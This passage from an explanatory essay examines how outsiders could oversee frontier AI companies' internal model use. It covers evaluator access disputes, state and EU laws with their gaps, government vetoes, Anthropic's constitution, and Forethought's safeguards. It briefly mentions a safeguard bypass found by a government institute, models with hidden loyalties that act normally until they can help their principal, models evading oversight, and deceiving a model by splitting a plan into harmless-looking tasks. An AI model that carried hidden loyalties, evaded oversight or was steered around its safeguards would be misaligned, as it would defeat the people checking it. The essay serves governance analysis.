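Apollo's researchers may discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised. They cannot publish what they learn in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. An employee would therefore have difficulty using Apollo to reveal a problem that management was hiding.

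Altman had promised employee-like access, but several critics say these terms fall well short of it. Zvi notes that the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that none of the four projects checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, but the agreed assessment covers a single training run.

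Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also consider the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise and believe the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Their dismissals may have influenced their view, but they had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation and knew how the company dealt with evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact signed in September. Zvi points out that the announcement did not mention Altman's promise.

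In early December Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo, one of the evaluators, joined the critics. Meinke said that OpenAI was not providing the promised access and had taken the evaluation to cover only part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access, which was only initial, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), so outsiders cannot yet tell who is right.

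Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, judged the access insufficient and expects Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Readers would learn little about the models from such a report, but they would know not to treat the evaluation as reassurance.

None of the reported terms at either company lets an evaluator halt a training run or switch off an internal model. An evaluator can leave or refuse to vouch for the company. Either would embarrass a company that had promised independent scrutiny, but the company could continue its work and invite another evaluator.

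A government evaluator can be in the same position. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a general way around its safeguards after six hours of expert testing. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and released the model even though the institute could not properly test the final version, as the newsletter Transformer reports in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

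An evaluator's findings can still make it harder for a company to ignore its own rules. Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the November study with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out safety measures for increasingly capable models. Zvi reports that she thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in research. Her reading puts pressure on Anthropic but doesn't bind it, because the company wrote the policy and can revise it.

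### What the law requires for internal use

Legislators can demand information without a company's consent. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how four sets of rules treated internal deployment as of January 2026: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice, and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

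The two state laws are nearly identical on internal use. Both require a large frontier developer to publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks from its own use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must review these assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company. It must also send regulators confidential summaries of the risks. The laws differ mainly in their rules on incidents, registration and whistleblowers.

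| Requirement | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every quarter | Every quarter |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline when death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Developers must register | No | Yes, with renewal every two years |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for staff who handle critical safety risks | No |

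The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. The main exemption is for systems built and used only for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that a model used to speed up commercial AI development should not qualify for it.

European regulators may still learn little about models used only internally. Developers must submit their most detailed safety reports when they place a model on the market. For an internal model, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes. However, one passage of the Act treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system in use. Kwon and Casper suggest that this applies to internal systems, in which case developers might have to submit the detailed reports for those too. Regulators or courts will have to decide whether it applies.

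#### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these rules, one of which is unclear scope. Neither state law defines "extensive" internal use, so a company could describe a model as still under development while its staff relied on it every day. Development and use are hard to separate because a model that helps with research is doing useful work and being tested at the same time.

Another gap is that the rules rely on occasional assessments of systems that change constantly. A company might assess a model in January, then retrain it daily in February and connect it to new tools. By March the model could have very different abilities, even if no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure under the company's own criteria. At the pace Anthropic trained new models in 2026, a single quarterly summary could cover several.

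Regulators still depend on companies for nearly all their information. Internal models do not generate the user reports, press coverage and outside research that public models do. The state laws require summaries rather than the underlying test results, and they give regulators no independent way to verify those summaries. In some cases regulators cannot demand information until they know that the law covers a developer, but they need that information to find out. New York's register lists developers but not the models they use.

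These are largely disclosure laws. A developer that files its summaries on time and follows its own framework can keep using a model that worries the regulator. The proposed federal law would go further and ban the deployment of models that do not comply, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer. A company could therefore use such a model internally without breaching the ban. The European Commission can demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk or withdraw a model from the market, but withdrawal would not affect a model that was never on the market.

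#### Better disclosure

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes that developers disclose information on the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of their internal models. It considers the benefits and risks of disclosure in each category. Developers could disclose this information in public documents, such as the system cards that accompany new models, or in the confidential reports required by law.

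Information on usage and governance would be especially useful for judging who controls a model. A developer might disclose what share of its computing power goes to AI research, how many employees can use its best model, and who can approve a version without the usual refusals. If the number of users fell suddenly, a regulator would have warning that executives were keeping the model to themselves. These disclosures would reveal much less to competitors than training methods would, though a rival could still learn something from how the developer divides its computing power.

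Fuller reports would narrow the second and third gaps, but a regulator would still need inspectors to check the reports. Kwon and Casper compare AI with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work at the plants and see monitoring data in real time. AI evaluators with similar access would be much harder for a company to mislead, especially if the government appointed them.

### Letting a government say no

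Amodei has proposed that the government be able to block internal deployments as well as releases when the risk is unacceptable. His proposal would pass the stricter test because an outside body could stop a company from using its own model.

The US government already has some influence over releases. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific legal authority to block the expansion, and Anthropic could in theory have refused. In June the White House told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* reports that Altman told staff the government would approve customers one by one during a preview period.

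Both interventions restricted outsiders and left the companies' own use alone. A government that can block only releases may even narrow control, because the developer's staff can keep using a model that the public cannot. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went further and applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, but it did not stop American staff from using the models for research.

State governments can also seek control through negotiation and lawsuits. The attorneys general who negotiated OpenAI's restructuring secured commitments on safety and security. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), these cover internal decisions such as how to test an unreleased model and how soon to resume training after an incident. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents that the state said showed a "loss of control". A court might eventually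 order the company to change its practices, but lawsuits are slow and usually follow the harm.

To block internal use effectively, officials would have to know that a model existed before its developer came to rely on it, and they would need enough expertise to judge the risk. They could also abuse the power, for example by approving a favoured company's models faster or demanding that a developer remove safeguards in return for permission. This concern is realistic, since a court found the supply-chain designation to be unlawful retaliation against Anthropic.

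Published criteria, time limits and appeals to a court would reduce the danger and make the power a better way of widening control. Voters can at least indirectly influence a regulator that acts under a public law and reports to a legislature. They have much less influence over private requests from the White House to a company.

### A model that refuses its own developer

A safeguard inside the model would not depend on officials finding out in time. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help individuals or small groups seize power illegitimately, even when the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether the people seeking power are using a fair process or resorting to fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

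Like Forethought, Anthropic worries that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal can stop an illegitimate seizure of power. It therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such attempts have needed, and to refuse to help, as a person might.

Replacing many people with copies of one model can make an illegitimate plan less likely to be blocked. If a plan needs 20 people, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing, all 20 would cooperate only about 12 per cent of the time. Twenty copies of the same model would probably all make the same decision, so with the same 10 per cent chance of refusal the plan would go ahead about 90 per cent of the time. The model would have to refuse about 88 per cent of the time to block the plan as often as the 20 people would.

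Real people are less independent than this, and a leader can choose supporters who are unlikely to object. A well-trained model might also refuse much more reliably than a frightened official. But a leader who finds one way to deceive the model, such as splitting the plan into tasks that look like ordinary security work or data analysis, can use it on every copy.

The greater weakness is that Anthropic writes the rule and controls the training. Anthropic also asks Claude not to resist retraining or shutdown through deception or sabotage, because nobody can yet verify that a model's values are good enough to justify overruling human correction. Claude could therefore refuse an illegitimate order, but under the constitution it should not resist in these ways if Anthropic's leaders decided to train a version that obeyed.

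They might not even need to retrain it. Kwon and Casper note that developers often use "helpful-only" models internally, designed to comply with any request. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its mainstream, generally available models, and some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. So the rule may be weakest in the versions that only insiders can use.

Publishing the rule still gives it some force, because employees and evaluators can compare an internal model's behaviour with the published text and ask why it differs. As long as retraining requires people, those people can object or refuse. The rule can stop a particular misuse, but it doesn't give more people a say over the model, and it lasts only as long as the people in charge of training keep it.

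### Forethought's safeguards

Forethought proposes several measures to prevent a small group from using AI to seize power. Some would make it harder to remove rules like Anthropic's without anyone noticing.

One way to widen control without wider release is to audit models for hidden loyalties, such as the loyalty to a chief executive in Forethought's scenario, which a published constitution would not reveal. Auditors would need to examine the model's training as well as its behavior, since a loyal model might act normally until it had a chance to help the person it was loyal to. They would also need to do this before the model helped train other models. Because an audit alone cannot stop a company from proceeding, its value depends on whether the company has to wait for the result and who can act on a bad one.

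Forethought also wants rules for how companies use AI internally. A company might, for example, record all high-stakes uses and require two people to approve any use of a model without its normal safeguards. The second approval might add little protection if both people worked for the same chief executive. If one of them answered to an independent body instead, that body could stop a misuse before it began, but it could also delay urgent safety research. The rule would therefore work best if it covered only a few dangerous uses.

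Another proposal is to share the most capable models among several institutions, but not the general public, so that no group has exclusive access. A legislature could use such a model to analyse a company's reports, and a court could use it to check technical evidence. These institutions could not stop the company from using the model, but their tools would no longer be much weaker than those of its executives.

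Like partner programmes, shared access adds some risk of misuse with each additional institution. If the developer could withdraw access at its discretion, a legislature, much like a partner in Project Glasswing, would have a reason to avoid offending the company it was supposed to check. A right of access set out in law would protect the legislature better, as long as the developer also had to supply the version its own staff used.
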